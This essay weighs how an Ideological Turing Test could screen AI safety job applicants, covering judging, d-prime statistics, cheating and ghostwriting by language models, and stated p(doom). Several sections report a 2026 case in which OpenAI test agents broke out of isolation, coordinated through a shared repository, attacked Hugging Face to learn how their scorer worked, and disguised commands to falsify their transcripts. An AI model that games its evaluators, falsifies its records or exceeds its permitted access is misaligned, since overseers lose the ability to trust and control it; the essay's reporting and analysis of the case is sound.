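Each pessimist judge reads 20 of the 50 texts, two by each writer, and labels each one "real" or "impostor". The judges don't know the writers' names or how many of the texts are real. They also give a reason for each label, so the company can see whether they noticed a wrong argument or just an odd tone. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (2015) recommends combining counting and interpretation in this way, with researchers planning both together from the start.

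The outsiders are included to test the judges. If the pessimists judging the test believe an applicant as often as they believe real pessimists, he may have written very well, or they may be unable to recognize any impostor. If they also believe the outsiders, we can't conclude anything about the applicant from their judgments.

The texts that applicants write in their own voices are a control for writing skill. Suppose two skeptics write as pessimists, and pessimists believe each of them 60 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for real pessimists. Skeptics believe the first applicant's own-voice texts 75 percent of the time and the second's only 50 percent. The second applicant seems to write unconvincingly whatever he argues, so his shortfall as a pessimist is weaker evidence that he misunderstands pessimism. His low own-voice score could also mean that he hurried or that he holds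 an unusual kind of skepticism that other skeptics don't recognize. The company should treat a low control score as a warning sign and not subtract one percentage from the other.

### Prompts with no stock answer

A good prompt calls for an answer that an applicant can't copy from a summary of the pessimists' case. The company could ask him to write as a pessimist and explain where he disagrees with other pessimists, or to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that an AI that takes instructions too literally would fail in low-stakes uses first. It could also ask about an incident, either invented or real. Judges will already have thought about a real one, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

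In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organization METR on August 26, describes what happened next. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face.

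Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained commands that the agents had disguised, apparently as small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim in falsifying transcripts was always to trick the scorer, not people.

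The company would give every writer this summary so that those who followed the news more closely wouldn't have an advantage. It would then ask: "The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, not people. Does that make the incident more or less worrying?"

An impostor who knew pessimism only from films might reply that the machines wanted to escape. In *Going rogue*, Olle Haggstrom instead accepted cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley's claim that the models didn't develop an agenda of their own. But he compared the agents to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by pursuing, with relentless competence, the goal people gave it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, answered the prompt more directly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but easily could have been if they had concentrated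 on human investigators instead of the scorer.

An impostor would find other reactions harder to guess. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a LessWrong post, calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents hacked Hugging Face, because otherwise nobody outside OpenAI would have known about the failures there. Some commenters on LessWrong's page for METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attacked the terms of the inquiry, whereas an impostor might expect pessimists to welcome the report as proof that they were right. OpenAI had limited the inquiry to one main week and seven questions and could redact non-public information. One commenter denied that it was independent in any sense.

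Skeptics explained the same events differently. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport described an agent as an ordinary program that asks a language model for the next step, carries it out and asks again. He argued that the result of thousands of unsupervised steps will drift from the original goal, as a message does in a game of telephone. He blamed OpenAI for running such a system and doubted that the agents' written reasoning revealed why they acted. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, likewise blamed neglected engineering practices. She thought that talk of autonomous models helped OpenAI avoid responsibility.

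A follow-up prompt could ask the applicant to answer Newport as a pessimist would. One of Newport's readers did this by arguing that describing the agents as having goals leads to testable predictions. One such prediction is that the agents probably wouldn't have done much of what they did if they hadn't believed the scorer would check how they got their answers. An applicant would need more than the pessimists' vocabulary to come up with this reply.

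The incident also shows why the company can't sort people by reputation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a well-known critic of claims about language models, but in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he called for the industry to slow down or pause. If the company looked for skeptics among people who think language models are overrated, it could choose a judge who agrees with much of what pessimists want. It is also unclear whether Haggstrom and Cotra would endorse the statement about stopping now, so the company would have to ask them before using either as a judge.

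### Why the baseline texts must be recent

The accepted account of the break-in changed within weeks. In July, Newport wrote in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that the model had planned to break into a server that stored the solutions. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the AI thought the answer key might be there. Cotra had wrongly assumed the same before she joined the investigation, and she lists four other mistakes, including about the number of agents and how much they helped one another at the expense of their own tasks. Newport added a correction on September 1, after METR's report. He had described the swarm as a few programs that each launched helpers, but the report implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate programs.

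A sincere text from July might therefore look fake to a judge in October because it gets the motive wrong. An applicant writing in October would have the corrected facts, and could look more authentic than a real pessimist for that reason alone. Opinions can also change. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the episode had jolted researchers and executives into a new understanding of what safety requires. The real pessimists should therefore write in the same week as the applicants and from the same summary, and the company should collect new texts after any event of this size.

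The prompts also need replacing. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* now presents the break-in as a warning shot, so an applicant can learn a general pessimist reading in a few minutes. The question about the scorer is still harder than "What does the Hugging Face incident show?", but it will get easier as people publish more answers.

### Who can judge in a small field

Brand and colleagues chose raters by their stated position, and the raters spent about ten seconds on each argument, which was reasonable for a question about agreement. But a judge on AI risk has to decide whether 400 words about an automated scorer could come from someone who shares the judge's view. A person can sincerely expect doom without knowing how other pessimists would argue the point. A qualified judge therefore needs to endorse the company's statement and know the arguments, for example from working or writing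 on the subject.

It may be hard to find enough pessimists. The design needs 24, because the four who write texts can't judge their own. People who think companies must stop building superintelligence may not want to help one of those companies hire. If the strictest refuse, the panel will consist of milder pessimists, and the company will be testing for a different view from the one it wrote down.

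Judges may know the baseline writers. Someone who has read a colleague's posts for years will often recognize the prose and label the text "real" without considering its argument. The company could recruit baseline writers who publish little, such as doctoral students, and ask judges after each text whether they think they know who wrote it. It should discard the vote if they do, along with any vote by a judge who has worked with an applicant.

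Editing would disguise the writers better, but it could also remove clues the judges need, such as the insults the British researchers took out. The company should probably only correct the spelling and make the layout uniform.

### Turning votes into d-prime

The company needs two percentages for each applicant: how often judges called the real pessimists' texts real, and how often they called his texts real. D-prime (written d′) combines them:

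d′ = z(share of real texts called real) − z(share of impostor texts called real)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Shares of 70 and 60 percent become 0.52 and 0.25, and the difference between them, d′, is about 0.27. A low d′ is good for the applicant. Zero means judges believed him as often as they believed real pessimists, and a negative value means they believed him more often.

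D-prime is more informative than the applicant's 60 percent on its own because judges differ in how suspicious they are. Suppose a second panel calls only 40 percent of the real texts and 30 percent of the applicant's texts real. His success rate has halved, but d′ is still 0.27, because the second panel also doubts real pessimists more. This general tendency to answer "real" or "impostor" is called response bias, and a common measure of it is

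c = −½ × [z(share of real texts called real) + z(share of impostor texts called real)]

The trusting panel's c is about −0.39 and the suspicious panel's is about +0.39. The sign convention varies, however. In Experimental History's account of the American party experiment, a positive c means that readers said "real" too often. The same formula gives that result if impostors are the thing to detect and the inputs are the shares of texts called "impostor". Comparing values of c from two studies therefore requires knowing which direction each uses.

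Mistakes in the baseline distort the applicant's d′ even if his texts stay the same and the judges treat him fairly. If out-of-date texts reduce the share for real pessimists from 70 to 50 percent, his d′ falls from 0.27 to −0.25, and he appears more convincing than they do. If the judges instead identify one of the four real pessimists and always call that person's texts real, while the other three still get 70 percent, the average rises to 77.5 percent and the applicant's d′ rises to about 0.50.

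The formula also fails when all the judges agree, because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent. A common fix is to add half a vote to each side of the count, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 95 percent.

### How much of the score is noise

A percentage based on a few votes can be far from the one that a large panel would give. Its standard error, the typical size of this gap, is

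√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true share and n the number of independent votes. At a true share of 50 percent, the standard error is 16 points with 10 votes, 8 points with 40 and 5 points with 100. An applicant whom half of all pessimists would believe could thus easily get 35 or 65 percent from a panel of ten.

Judges cast 40 votes on the applicant with a d′ of 0.27 and 160 on the four real pessimists combined, so the 95 percent confidence interval for his d′ runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. The company can't tell whether he was as convincing as a real pessimist or noticeably worse, and it can't rank him against another applicant who scored 0.4. It could still identify a bad imitation. If judges had believed him only 20 percent of the time, his d′ would be about 1.4, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.9.

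These intervals are too narrow if the votes aren't independent. Each judge votes twice on every writer, and judges who read the same forums may trust the same misleading cue. The four real pessimists who set the baseline may also be unrepresentative. In Libresco's test, judges believed some real atheists far more often than others, so replacing one of the pessimists could change every applicant's score.

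More judges don't help if all of them read the same text. A hundred votes on an applicant's answer about Hugging Face would show quite precisely how convincing that answer was, but he might have happened to know the incident well and might do badly on the next prompt. What matters here is reliability, the correlation to expect between applicants' scores on two equivalent tests. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how it grows with the number of texts:

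reliability of k texts = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one text. If r is 0.3, five texts have a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68, and ten have about 0.81. The 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured r for a test on AI risk. If r were 0.15, five texts would have a reliability of only 0.47. The formula also assumes that all the prompts measure the same ability equally well, which is doubtful if one prompt calls for a familiar argument and another for a reaction to a new incident.

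The company should therefore spread a fixed number of votes over several texts, as the design does with eight votes on each of five texts. The own-voice control has 20 votes on two texts, so the company should interpret its result more cautiously. In the example above, the difference between an applicant's two percentages has a standard error of 12 to 14 points, so only a large difference would be informative.

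### Essays, live questioning or a questionnaire

The same company could question applicants live or use a questionnaire. The table assumes that an essay judge needs a little over an hour, a live session takes half an hour, and 50 pessimists each spend 15 minutes on a survey. It doesn't include the applicants' own time.

| Format | Expert time | What the company gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
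| Essays | About 12 hours per applicant | 40 votes on five texts, plus the own-voice control | Applicants have time to look things up, and nobody can press them |
| Live questioning | About 40 hours per applicant | 40 votes on 40 conversations | Expensive, and questions differ between judges |
| Questionnaire | About 12 hours in total, for any number of applicants | The gap between predicted and actual answers | Applicants don't have to construct an argument |

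In live questioning, a judge types questions to an applicant and a real pessimist without knowing which is which. Each vote takes half an hour of two experts' time, the judge's and the pessimist's. The judge can follow up on a weak reply but may not know what to ask. Matthew Reisz of Times Higher Education once tried Collins's version, in which he questioned a man and a woman who was pretending to be a man. He confidently chose the wrong one. Having 20 judges read the log of a single conversation would take much less expert time per vote, but all their votes would then be about one performance.

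In a questionnaire, real pessimists rate their agreement with perhaps 30 statements on a scale of 0 to 10, and applicants predict the average rating for each. If pessimists average 8 on "The Hugging Face agents were dangerous because they pursued the goal they had" and an applicant predicts 5, the error is 3 points. The company averages these errors over all the statements. This method needs no judges, and nobody can be identified by their writing style. But an applicant could predict the averages well without being able to explain them, and the company would have to repeat the survey when opinions changed.

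The sensible combination that takes the least work is probably a questionnaire for all applicants and essays for those on the shortlist, with a short recorded interrogation in place of one essay. This is still a lot of work for a company that hires one safety reviewer a year. Several employers could share the baseline texts and the panel of judges if they all hired within the few weeks before the texts went out of date.

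## How can the test be gamed, and what prevents it?

The company's design works only if applicants write their own essays and tell the truth about what they believe, but the prospect of a well-paid job gives them a reason to have someone else write the essays or to lie about their beliefs. Even applicants who follow the rules will write whatever they think judges will label "real", which may have little to do with understanding pessimists.

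### Borrowed signs of sincerity

The easiest way to game the test is to copy the features that make a text sound sincere. A skeptic writing as a pessimist could describe the evening he first read Yudkowsky, use "corrigibility" without explaining it, and ramble a little. The reader who recognized a genuine party statement by its length and local anecdote might well have believed him.

The other side's vocabulary is surprisingly hard to copy. In *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan listed questions that could expose him, including any that required knowing how a subculture currently talks. He thought a 1930s liberal would be easier to imitate in some ways than a contemporary one. He also worried about questions that asked directly for arguments, because he would get carried away and forget what believers take for granted. A skeptic imitating a pessimist makes the same mistake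 if he spends a paragraph proving that nobody fully understands language models, because a pessimist writing for other pessimists would hardly bother to argue that.

The company can set a fixed length, forbid personal stories and give every writer a short glossary. The same rules have to apply to the real pessimists, or judges will spot them by their anecdotes. But the real pessimists then lose some of their usual ways of showing that they mean it, so judges may reject more of them. Judges' reasons for their votes offer another check, but someone who doesn't know who wrote what should sort those reasons, under a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise the company could throw out the votes that hurt a favorite.

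A more cautious impostor can avoid writing anything that people would object to. "AI may be extremely dangerous, and we should act before it is too late" gives a judge no reason to suspect an impostor, and Yeomans found that imitations tend to be milder than genuine statements. The prompt can require writers to take a specific position, for example by asking them to name a popular safety measure that pessimists consider useless. Judges could also say whether each text contains a claim that a well-informed skeptic would deny. This pushes writers toward extreme statements, and a real pessimist with moderate opinions might fail, so the company should check how often the baseline texts pass before it holds a failure against anyone.

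Vagueness helps applicants most when judges call most texts real, as they did in the party study. Comparing applicants with real pessimists corrects for this leniency, but it can't recover distinctions that the judges never made. The company could instead show a judge two answers to the same prompt, one by an applicant and one by a pessimist, and ask which is real, so that the judge can't accept both. But the result depends partly on which pessimist wrote the other answer, so each answer has to appear in several pairs, which takes more reading.

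Another way to game the test is recitation, which Noah Smith raised on Noahpinion (2014). New prompts are the main defense, but an experiment from 2026 suggests another. For *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, Leal, Vrij and colleagues interviewed 171 people about subjects such as abortion and Covid vaccines. About half pretended to hold the opposite of their real opinion. Half of all the interviewees first watched an actor make well-known arguments for the position they were about to defend. Honest speakers who had seen the video scored an average of 5.29 out of 7 for eloquence, against 4.35 for those who hadn't. Pretenders averaged 4.25 with the video and 4.19 without it. Both groups repeated some of the actor's arguments, but only the honest speakers seem to have become more eloquent.

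The company could therefore give all writers the pessimists' best-known essay before they start. Applicants would then gain nothing by reciting it, and real pessimists might have more to add. The evidence for this is thin, because a direct test found no statistically significant difference in how the video affected the two groups, and the answers were spoken and on familiar topics. The company would also no longer be able to tell who already knew the pessimists' basic case.

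### A pessimist who claims to be a skeptic

Job applicants may lie about their own views, which Libresco's volunteers had little reason to do. Suppose one of the four applicants privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent but tells the company 2 percent. The company takes him for a skeptic and asks him to write five essays as a pessimist, which he does sincerely. Judges call his essays real 70 percent of the time, the same rate as for the other pessimists, so his d-prime is zero. An honest skeptic who worked hard to understand the other side gets 60 percent and a d-prime of 0.27. The liar appears to have the greater cognitive range, even though he only described his own opinions.

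A participant may also lie about his own views to fit in. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's hiring, claims that candidates who discuss only product-level risks are unlikely to pass the company's "culture interview". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one applicant had to say how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Someone on the anonymous site Blind claimed to have answered honestly that this would not make them happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Anyone who reads the post knows to avoid that answer. At such a company, a skeptic is more likely to pose as a pessimist than the reverse, and an ITT would then ask him to write as a skeptic, which is his real view.

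The two texts that each applicant writes in his own voice offer some protection, because the liar has to write them as a skeptic and convince skeptical judges. But the texts get only 20 votes between them. If half of all skeptics would believe him, his score could easily fall anywhere between 28 and 72 percent, and many honest applicants would score in the same range. And if skeptics are as easy to imitate as Republicans and Democrats were, the judges may not be able to tell him from a real skeptic.

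Leal and colleagues designed their interview to catch this kind of lie. The interviewer asks for all the reasons behind a person's opinion, then asks the person to play devil's advocate and argue against it. Honest people have usually thought harder about their own side, so their second answer is worse. It scored 1.39 points lower for eloquence and 1.60 points lower for passion on the seven-point scale. The liars' two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.01 points, although their "devil's advocate" answer was what they believed. Leal and colleagues had expected this, because liars prepare the false case and try to sound consistent. In the first study of the method, *Detecting true and false opinions* (2010), 25 observers also saw no clear difference between liars' two answers.

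Such differences are too small to screen job applicants reliably, although CREST, a British center for security research, tells practitioners they are large enough to notice during an interview. Leal and colleagues equate an effect of 0.8 standard deviations with 79 percent correct classifications, but 79 percent is the share of honest people who would score above the average liar. If the two groups are equally large and equally varied, the best single cutoff classifies only about 66 percent of people correctly. Even the difference in passion, their largest overall effect at 0.96, gives about 68 percent. If 10 of 100 applicants were lying, a company using that cutoff would suspect about 7 of the liars and 28 honest people.

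Another flaw is that the method treats equal eloquence on both sides as a sign of lying. This matters more here than in security work, because an employer using an ITT hopes to find that eloquence. A skeptic who could explain pessimism as well as his own view would be the best candidate, but he would also look most like a liar. Leal and colleagues also chose topics on which each person felt strongly, so an honest researcher with a lukewarm opinion might look like a liar too.

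Earlier writing is more promising when it exists. If the applicant with the supposed 2 percent signed a call to halt AI development last year, the company can ask him about it. In an experiment with 150 people, Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2023), in *Combining the Devil's Advocate Approach and Verifiability Approach to Assess Veracity*, asked interviewees for checkable evidence of their opinions, such as named people or social media activity. Liars offered about as much as honest people did, so a company would have to read the evidence, not just ask whether there is any. But many junior applicants have published nothing on AI risk, and others have sincerely changed their minds, perhaps because of the Hugging Face break-in. Using old posts to reject people would also teach researchers to keep their doubts private.

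With a second target position, the company wouldn't need to know what the applicant believes. It could ask him to write as Marc Andreessen, who dismisses people who fear AI. A follower of Narayanan and Kapoor and a secret pessimist would both have to imitate a view they don't hold. The essays would measure how well they do this, though they wouldn't show whether an applicant had lied about his own view. However, the company would need judges who agree with Andreessen, and a safety reviewer may seldom have to answer his view.

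The company could also assign sides by coin toss after applicants have reported their views. The liar would have to write as a skeptic half the time, which is the harder essay for him. But an honest skeptic would also get his own side half the time and have an easy test, so the results would depend too much on chance.

A better design is to have every applicant write the same number of texts for each side, and to rank applicants by the weaker of their two results. Everyone then gets the same tasks, so an applicant gains nothing on the test by lying about his view. If the pessimist convinces the skeptics as well, he has shown the range the company was looking for, though he started from the opposite view. The company still won't know what he believes or that he lied. It will also need known skeptics to write baseline texts and more judges who are skeptics, which could nearly double the 12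 hours of expert time per applicant.

### Language models as ghostwriters

The American party experiment dates from 2019, before ChatGPT. Experimental History points out that it was harder then to produce human-sounding text on demand. An applicant can now ask a language model to write 400 words about any incident as a pessimist would, with a few typos included.

Readers often fail to notice that a language model wrote a text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell the work of six language models, including small ones, from that of human writers. People who claimed expertise in the subject did better, but claimed expertise accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of 0.35). The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that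 teachers frequently attributed poor model-written texts to students, and that models could persuasively imitate students' personal reflections. An anecdote in an essay therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

In philosophy, which is closer to the debate on AI risk, models as old as GPT-3 could produce texts comparable to those of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, according to *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research. Trained experts did better than chance at telling machine-written philosophy from human work, but not by as much as researchers had expected. Users and therapists in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) did well above chance at recognizing model-written advice. But employers shouldn't rely on their own ability to detect AI use. Fortune (2025) cited data in which around 74 percent of hiring managers said they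 could spot it in an application, but nobody had checked whether they were right.

These readers had to say whether a person or a machine wrote a text, whereas a judge in an ITT has to say whether the writer is a real pessimist, so a fluent but generic essay could still fail. Asking about recent events may make it a little harder to cheat with a model. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) notes that models impersonating a community, such as physicists, mainly reflect the views in their training data and may lag behind changes of opinion. It adds that letting a model look up new documents can reduce the lag. An applicant could get the same effect by pasting in METR's report and a dozen reactions to it.

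Comparing the essay with the applicant's earlier writing is no longer a safe check either. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a study called IMPersona, in which researchers gave models people's text-message histories and had the models impersonate those people in chats with their acquaintances. The best predictors of whether acquaintances noticed were their experience with AI and how often they texted the person. So the people most likely to notice a fake are the applicant's friends and colleagues, whom the company has to exclude as judges.

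AI companies have different rules on applicants' use of AI. Anthropic at first told applicants not to use AI in their applications, and a spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2025) said the company wanted to assess "genuine interest and motivations". It relaxed the rule in July 2025. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) lets applicants use Claude, the company's language model, to polish a first draft they wrote themselves and to prepare for interviews, but not in take-home assessments or live interviews unless Anthropic says so. According to a 2026 Huxiu account, Anthropic also bans AI in all five interview rounds, whereas Google allows its Gemini model in technical interviews. In their LessWrong guide to AI safety interviews, Yong and Joseph, a researcher and a manager of AI safety programs, report that each safety organization, and often each team, has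 its own approach.

Under Anthropic's rules, an Ideological Turing test essay written at home would count as a take-home assessment. An applicant would be allowed to have Claude quiz him about pessimists the day before, but not to have it write any of the essay. The company would mostly have to trust him to follow this rule.

### Watching, questioning and following up

The most direct remedy is to have participants write under supervision, on a company computer without AI. This stops ghostwriting but not memorized answers. Five essays of 400 words could take most of a day. Two would fit into a morning, but if one essay has the reliability of 0.3 assumed earlier, two together have only 0.46, compared with 0.68 for five. The real pessimists must write under the same conditions, or the judges will compare hurried essays with polished ones.

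Live questioning also makes recitation harder, but a remote text chat doesn't prevent ghostwriting, including by a language model. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that language models passed a controlled version of Turing's original test. In an earlier study it cites, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time. The applicant should therefore answer in person or at a supervised computer.

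Having a panel read the log afterward saves expert time but may lose accuracy. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who only read transcripts were worse at telling humans from AI than the people who had asked the questions, and they did worse than chance overall. The company could have one well-informed pessimist ask the questions while others read the transcript and send in follow-ups. Video may not help, since when Leal and colleagues had raters score both transcripts and recordings, the transcripts separated honest speakers from liars more clearly. Raters in that study also scored the answers of people whose first language wasn't English as less predictable, a quality the researchers had expected to indicate honesty. ITT judges might also react to an applicant's English.

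The easiest safeguard is to question the applicant about his own text. For half an hour, a pessimist asks why he left out an obvious argument, which sentence other pessimists would dispute, and what evidence would change the mind of the pessimist he was imitating. Yong and Joseph tell applicants to expect similar questions about their own research, and count reciting correct concepts by rote as a weak answer. An applicant who studies a ghostwritten essay well enough to defend it against an expert has still cheated, but he has also learned a good deal about the pessimists' view, so his result is less misleading.

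Essays that applicants write at home are the easiest to fake. The company would get better value for money from two supervised essays followed by half an hour of questions.

### Judges and baseline writers with an interest

Rathi, Bergen and Jones point out in *Judging the Judges* that a Turing test also tests the judge. In a small field, the judge may also have a motive to vote dishonestly. A pessimist who recognizes a skeptic he dislikes can label both of the skeptic's texts "impostor" and invent a reason. One such judge controls only 2 of the 40 votes, but five control 10. If those five would otherwise have judged his texts genuine 60 percent of the time, their votes lower his result from 60 to 45 percent and raise his d-prime from 0.27 to 0.65.

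Paying judges for accuracy, as the party experiment did, makes this worse, because a judge who recognizes an applicant knows that "impostor" is the correct answer. The company has to rely on anonymity and on screening judges for connections to applicants. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a LessWrong post about testing machines, includes a proposal to use new questions and judges each time, publish the anonymized data, and have a committee check for conflicts of interest. Published data would let outsiders notice if five judges always voted together against one person. But new judges are hard to find when the company already needs 24 pessimists, and applicants may not want their essays online.

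Baseline writers can distort the result too. Suppose three of the four real pessimists each convince 70 percent of the judges, but the fourth writes something so odd that only 20 percent believe it. The average falls to 57.5 percent, and the applicant with 60 percent now looks more convincing than the average real pessimist. The fourth writer may be helping a friend, or may have written in a hurry, as the runner-up in ozymandias's test thought he had. Pessimists who wanted to keep skeptics out could raise the average by agreeing on a phrase that friendly judges would recognize.

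The company could compare applicants with the pessimists' median, which stays at 70 percent in this example, instead of their average. It could also pay baseline writers according to how many judges believe them, but then they might imitate the popular image of a pessimist instead of writing what they think. It should not drop the odd text just because it is odd, since some real pessimists are unusual. Recruiting eight writers instead of four would reduce each writer's influence.

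### Coaching and what it teaches

Some applicants will pay for help once they know the format. Axios reported that candidates for AI jobs were spending thousands of dollars on private coaching or mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. According to The Decoder, some spend an average of $4,600, and the coaches are current OpenAI and Anthropic employees who work anonymously. One of these coaches could judge a client's essay, so the company should ask its judges whether they coach applicants.

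The test won't stay secret, because applicants talk about it, as the post on Blind shows. The company could publish the format, several old prompts and a few baseline texts, so that everyone can prepare for free. It would then have to write new prompts for every round, and applicants would learn from the published texts what a convincing pessimist sounds like. Paid coaching would still give an advantage, especially if Yong and Joseph are right that practicing with a person helps more than practicing with AI.

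The training may also teach applicants to understand pessimists, depending on what they practice. A coach who supplies the right vocabulary and a believable anecdote improves only the imitation, but one who argues against the applicant for an hour and makes him answer as a pessimist may teach him how the beliefs fit together. Gamba and colleagues ran debates that resembled the second kind of coaching, but they measured the students' opinions and feelings, not whether the students understood the other side better afterward. They also suggest that language models could support or simulate such debates, which would make this kind of practice inexpensive.

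An experiment could test whether practice improves understanding or only teaches people to pass. Researchers would randomly assign skeptics to be coached in the surface signs of a pessimist, to debate pessimists, or to do nothing. Everyone would then write essays on new prompts and predict how real pessimists would answer a questionnaire. If coaching raised the essay scores but not the accuracy of the predictions, it would have taught people to pass without understanding more. If debating raised both, an employer might want its staff to train for the test, but an applicant's score would partly reflect how recently they had practiced and whether they had pessimists to debate.

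## Does a test result tell an employer more than a stated probability of catastrophe?

AI safety organizations already put applicants through several rounds of tests. An ITT is worth adding only if employers would learn something from it that they wouldn't learn from those tests or a quick question about p(doom).

### What employers ask for now

METR's *Careers* page lists a code screen, take-home work tests, technical interviews, behavioral interviews, and an in-person work trial that typically lasts about two days. Applicants usually go through some or all of these, and METR pays them for the work tests and the trial. *Our Hiring Process* describes a similar process at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch holds a coding interview, a technical interview, and an hour-long conversation with the manager, then pays applicants to complete a 5-to-10-hour skills assessment,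 which it grades anonymously.

Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* describes live coding for technical roles and conversational interviews for others, such as policy and operations. The company uses the conversations to learn how candidates think through problems and what draws them to the work. Axios reported that every candidate also has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. Candidates have to describe a moral quandary they faced and how they handled it. A former employee said that the company suggests the questions but doesn't fully script them, so two candidates may get different ones.

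According to Yong and Joseph, some organizations devote one or two interview rounds to AI safety, and others devote the whole process to it. An interviewer might ask how to design an evaluation that detects deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. The interviewer might also ask which alignment problems are most neglected, or what would change the candidate's mind about their own research. Yong and Joseph think some interviewers may also be checking whether a candidate's instincts match the team's.

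None of these accounts mentions an ITT or a request for a p(doom), although a candidate who names the most neglected problems reveals a good deal about his prior. The question about changing one's mind comes closest to an ITT, because a good answer requires knowing the best case against one's own view. But the candidate answers as himself, and nobody who holds the opposing view checks his answer.

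### What a stated prior reveals

An employer can ask for a candidate's p(doom) in a minute, and the answer probably helps predict which problems the candidate will want to work on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Asked to rate their agreement from 1 to 5 with the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and about 90 percent of the people Field contacted didn't reply. The survey also can't show whether worry led people into safety work or the work made them worry.

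Two people who give similar probabilities of catastrophe can make very different choices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 10 to 20 percent and Dario Amodei's at 10 to 25 percent. Hinton left Google over his fears about AI, while Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models. An employer who wants to know what a candidate would work on can ask, as Yong and Joseph's interviewers do.

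A bigger weakness of a stated probability is that it doesn't show the reasons behind it. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024. Nora Belrose gave about a 1 percent chance to an AI takeover and about 5 percent to permanent, extreme inequality, which she thought could be worse than death for the world. Her p(doom) could be about 1 percent or about 6 percent, depending on whether inequality counts as doom. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in institutions such as banks, and that the economy would collapse. Alex Turner thought an AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to.

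These three could all have reported 5 percent and still wanted different safeguards. Belrose favored open-source AI because it would spread power more widely, while another expert considered the misuse of open-source models an existential threat. Many of the experts the interviewer asked for a probability complained that the question wasn't helpful. All 17 took the risk at least somewhat seriously, and none came from MIRI, so the reasons behind estimates must vary even more across the whole field.

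More recent forecasts have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's 2026 decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected early government restrictions took the decision as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected later restrictions argued that governments wouldn't need to act if companies held back voluntarily. Their forecasts alone would not show that they disagreed about what the decision meant, or whether either group had considered the other's interpretation.

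Someone with a low p(doom) may still take safety work seriously. In Field's survey, 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. An employer who screened out everyone with a low p(doom) would lose these people along with those who don't care about the risks.

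Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked about two milestones that sound almost identical. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave a 50 percent chance only by 2116 that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Wording had a smaller but still noticeable effect on answers about disaster. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

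Candidates who volunteer a p(doom) may be answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, any existential catastrophe, or humanity's permanent loss of power. An employer can fix this by asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The answers would then be comparable, but they still wouldn't include reasons.

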